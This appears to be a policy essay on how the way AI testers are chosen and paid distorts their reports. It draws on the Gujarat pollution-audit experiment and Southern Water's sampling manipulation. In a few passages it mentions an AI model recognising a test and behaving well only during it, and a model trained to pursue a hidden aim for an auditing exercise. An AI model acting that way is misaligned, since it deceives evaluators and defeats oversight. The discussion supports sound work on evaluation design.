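If a rule requires a developer to spend $10 million on outside testing, the developer can give all of it to a firm known for finding few problems. A rule that requires a filter to catch 95 percent of attacks has the same weakness. A careful tester might write new attacks and find that the filter catches 88 percent of them, while a cheaper one might reuse published attacks and find that it catches 97 percent. The developer can comply by hiring the cheaper tester.

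A developer that chooses which test reports to publish can mislead the public even when every tester is honest. Suppose three testers each independently have a 60 percent chance of finding a certain flaw. A developer that hires one of them gets a clean report 40 percent of the time. If it hires all three, it gets at least one clean report 78 percent of the time and can publish only that one.

### What a tester gains from leniency

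A tester can do the work and report what it finds, or skip most of the work and hand in a clean report. Let *a* be the chance that honest work costs the tester the client, *V* the future profit from that client and *C* the cost saved by skipping work. If *d* is the chance that someone exposes a false report and *L* is what the tester would then lose, a false report pays when

*aV* + *C* > *dL*.

In the table, *V* is $3 million, *a* is one half, *C* is $800,000 and *L* is $5 million. Occasional checks expose 2 percent of false reports, and rechecking a fifth of all tests exposes 20 percent.

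| Who chooses the tester, and how often someone rechecks | Gain from a false report | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses, occasional checks | $2.3 million | $0.1 million |
| Developer chooses, a fifth rechecked | $2.3 million | $1 million |
| Outside body assigns, occasional checks | $0.8 million | $0.1 million |
| Outside body assigns, a fifth rechecked | $0.8 million | $1 million |

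Honest work is a tester's most profitable option only when an outside body assigns the tester and someone also rechecks the results. If the client still chooses the tester, keeping that client is worth the risk of being caught in a recheck. A tester who is assigned but never rechecked has no client to please, but can still save money by doing very little.

For AI testers, *V* includes access as well as money. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and computing credits from them. Lawrence Chan, who used to work there, told Axios in July 2026 that "you have to stay on their good side" because companies give access voluntarily. He attributed short test windows and limited access to this dependence. His account is evidence that testers face this pressure, but he gave no example of one softening a report.

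### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants that could pollute heavily have had to file a yearly audit with the state regulator. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollution. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

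The market still worked badly, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $510 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements. The longer project report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), adds that many of the most reputable auditors had scaled back or closed their audit business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

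The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits and randomly placed 233 of them in the new system. The other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
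2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

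Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. For airborne particles, auditors hired by the plants reported 73 percent of their readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but only 19 percent of repeat readings at those plants fell in that range.

Some firms worked under both systems at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when they worked for the central pool than when a plant hired them, so better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the improvement.

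Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, reports a 28 percent reduction. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. The estimate depends on a few very dirty plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, but they had good reason to think the extreme readings were real.

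The share of pollution readings within the limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most, which fits how the regulator punished violations. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 percent of cases. It did so in under 10 percent of cases when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit.

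More inspections alone had much less effect. The regulator also doubled its own visits to some plants, from two to four a year. According to preliminary results in the project report, inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but the plants did not significantly reduce their pollution.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests the pay had an effect of its own. The study lasted only two years, and the colleges that repeated the readings might have begun to collude with auditors if it had run longer.

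Gujarat adopted much of the new system statewide. According to 3ie (2019), a funder of the research, the regulator's leaders approved the changes in 2012 but did not introduce them until January 2015. Plants still pay for their audits, but software now assigns the auditors at random and the price is fixed.

### Which parts would work for AI

A fixed fee from a common pool would be easy to copy for AI testing. Repeat checks would work for some AI tests, because a second team can run the same tasks on the same saved version of a model. They would work less well for judgements, because two biologists may honestly disagree about whether a model's advice would help someone grow a pathogen, whereas two engineers who measure the same outlet should get similar numbers.

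Paying a tester for accuracy requires knowing the right answer, and planting a flaw in an AI model provides one. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by David Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. Anthropic ran a similar exercise in 2025, training a model to pursue a hidden aim and asking four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed could only send the model requests and had no access to its training data. A tester's accuracy therefore depends partly on access, and it would be unfair to cut a tester's pay for missing a flaw that the developer's restrictions had hidden.

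Random assignment is harder to copy in AI testing. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, in a commentary on OpenAI's proposed federal framework, writes that no meaningful pool of qualified frontier AI auditors exists yet. If only two organisations can test a model's knowledge of biology, a random draw between them does little to prevent the choice of a lenient tester. A new tester also needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year where they have to get to know a complicated client.

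The need for secrecy also complicates the choice of tester. Someone who examines an unreleased model may learn how its developer trained it, and might work for a rival next, whereas an auditor can measure a plant's waste water without learning much that a competitor would want. Developers would have a legitimate reason to reject some testers, but they could use the same reason as an excuse to reject strict ones. An outside body could decide these objections and require testers to wait before joining a rival.

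Better reports also led to cleaner plants because the regulator could act on them. The state could close a plant, cut off its electricity, or punish it for failing to file an audit. An accurate report on an AI model would have less effect if the developer could refuse the tester access, or could release the model regardless of the findings.

Plants in the experiment still knew the dates of audit visits in advance, so they could run their cleaning equipment just for those days. The same problem arises when an AI model recognises a test and behaves well during it, and paying the tester differently does not fix it.

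### When English water companies tested themselves

England went further than the old Gujarat system by letting companies do their own measuring. From 2010, water companies took the samples of treated sewage used to judge whether a treatment works met its environmental permit. They measured substances such as ammonia on dates planned in advance and reported the results to the Environment Agency.

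Ofwat found in 2019 that Southern Water had manipulated this sampling between 2010 and 2017. Staff stopped treated water from leaving some works when a sample was due, sometimes by taking sewage away in tankers. With nothing to sample, the works could not fail. The false results also helped the company avoid penalties for missing its performance targets. Those penalties gave it a reason to improve its figures, and because it monitored itself, it could do so without treating the sewage any better.

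Southern Water agreed to pay £126 million, nearly all of it as rebates to customers. In 2021, a court fined it another £90 million for 6,971 illegal sewage discharges between 2010 and 2015. Both payments came years after the conduct began.

Self-monitoring has also produced figures that embarrassed the water companies. By the end of 2023, they had fitted monitors to all of England's storm overflows, which release untreated sewage when the network is full. The monitors recorded about 3.6 million hours of spills in 2024. A company can less easily arrange a good result from a sensor that runs all year than from a sample taken on a known date, although it can still neglect a broken sensor.

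In July 2025, a government-commissioned review led by Jon Cunliffe recommended reforms, including more automated measurement, outside checks and public data. The government said it would end the self-monitoring system. The closest equivalent to the sensors at AI developers would be continuous records of what agents do, kept where the developers cannot edit them. Tests that developers schedule and run themselves are more like Southern Water's samples.

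### Four ways to pay for AI testing

A tester under no financial pressure can still depend on the developer for access or permission to publish. The table shows who usually controls each step.

| Arrangement | Who selects the tester | Who pays | Who grants access | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires the tester | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, or the tester if the contract allows |
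| Industry levy | Independent body | All developers, at a fixed rate | Developer, unless the law compels it | Independent body |
| State tests | Government | Taxpayers | Developer, unless the law compels it | Government, often only in part |
| Embedded evaluators | Usually the developer | Developer, or the evaluator's donors | Developer | Depends on the agreement |

Direct hiring is quick, and the developer can pick people who understand its systems. But it leaves all four decisions with the company being tested. A contract can limit the developer's control by fixing the fee in advance, giving the tester the right to publish and preventing the developer from ending the work early. Even then, the tester has an incentive to please the developer because it will want another contract next year.

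An industry levy would come closest to Gujarat's reform. A levy of 0.1 percent of revenue would raise about $67 million a year from Anthropic alone, based on its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The levy should depend on revenue because developers charged per test would save money by pressing for fewer tests. The body that spends the money would also need to be independent of the developers, who might want to appoint its board.

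US financial auditing shows that a levy can fund checks on auditors without solving the main problem, which is that a company can shop for a lenient auditor. After accounting scandals in the early 2000s, Congress created a nonprofit board that inspects and fines the auditors of public companies. The companies fund the board through compulsory fees, but they still choose and pay their own auditors.

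State testing removes the commercial link between tester and developer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has reported funding of £66 million a year, about as much as Anthropic took in every half-day in the third quarter of 2026. It has tested several leading models before release, but under voluntary agreements, because no UK law requires developers to hand over their models. A government tester can therefore depend on developers' goodwill for access as much as METR does. The institute publishes some of its findings and withholds others, partly because the details could help attackers.

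The United States has a similar arrangement. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before release. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In September, advocates asked the president to publish the confidential framework for these reviews, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews are strict if they don't know what the government tests.

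Khan argues that a government could test frontier models itself, because there are only about five frontier developers. Private assessors make more sense when there are too many companies for officials to handle. A draft bill in the House of Representatives implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, the US testing centre. Khan expects the main difficulty to be hiring experts, because AI companies pay them far more. Many recruits would come from those companies and might hope to return, so she wants rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period before they move between government and industry.

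Embedded evaluators work inside the company and can see much more than the finished model. An evaluator working with OpenAI's security staff might have questioned the decision to let a test continue after the alert that preceded the break-in at Hugging Face. But the developer can usually decide which evaluators to invite, what to show them and whether to renew the arrangement.

Evaluators who work alongside a developer's staff for months could also become reluctant to criticise them. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot remain impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are more hopeful, since the same audit firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant.

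### What the laws and pledges of 2025 and 2026 change

In the White House Accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI each promised to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document is not legally binding, sets no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise compliance and names no auditors. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that it does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a single test method. The companies will meet to develop the standards themselves.

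The Accord could therefore increase the amount of outside testing without making it more independent, because it does not prevent a company from choosing the cheapest evaluator. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes of a "giant loophole" in the deal. Both work for firms that sell such audits and would probably gain from stricter rules, but careful auditors in Gujarat did leave the market because competitors undercut them.

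State legislation has so far attracted attention mainly for making audits more common. OpenAI's framework, published in June 2026, names Illinois's SB 315 and the California and New York laws on frontier AI as a foundation for federal law. Under OpenAI's version, large developers would "annually retain an independent third party" to audit whether they follow safety requirements, including their own safety framework. The audit would be compulsory, but the developer would still choose and pay the auditor. To address this, Khan recommends rotating auditors and having them selected independently.

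As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers' safety practices, and would have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. That defence could be very valuable to developers, so lenient certifiers could charge more. If developers could choose among several certifiers, the state would have to withdraw approval from the lenient ones quickly. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This would raise the chance that someone exposes a false report (*d* in the formula above), but developers could still drop auditors they dislike.

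The embedded-evaluator pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI mostly change evaluators' access. Even when an evaluator takes no money from the developer, the developer still selects it and can decline to invite it back. Apollo Research will face the question of renewal when its four months inside OpenAI end.

None of these measures, as described here, takes both payment and selection away from the developer. OpenAI's framework includes some of what that would require. CAISI would certify the organisations that carry out periodic technical assessments, and could give grants to new ones, which would help with the shortage of testers. If Congress also let CAISI collect a fixed fee from each developer, assign a certified tester for several years and have another team repeat a sample of the tests, the system would resemble Gujarat's. The law would also have to require developers to give the assigned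 tester access, or they could still turn away a strict one.
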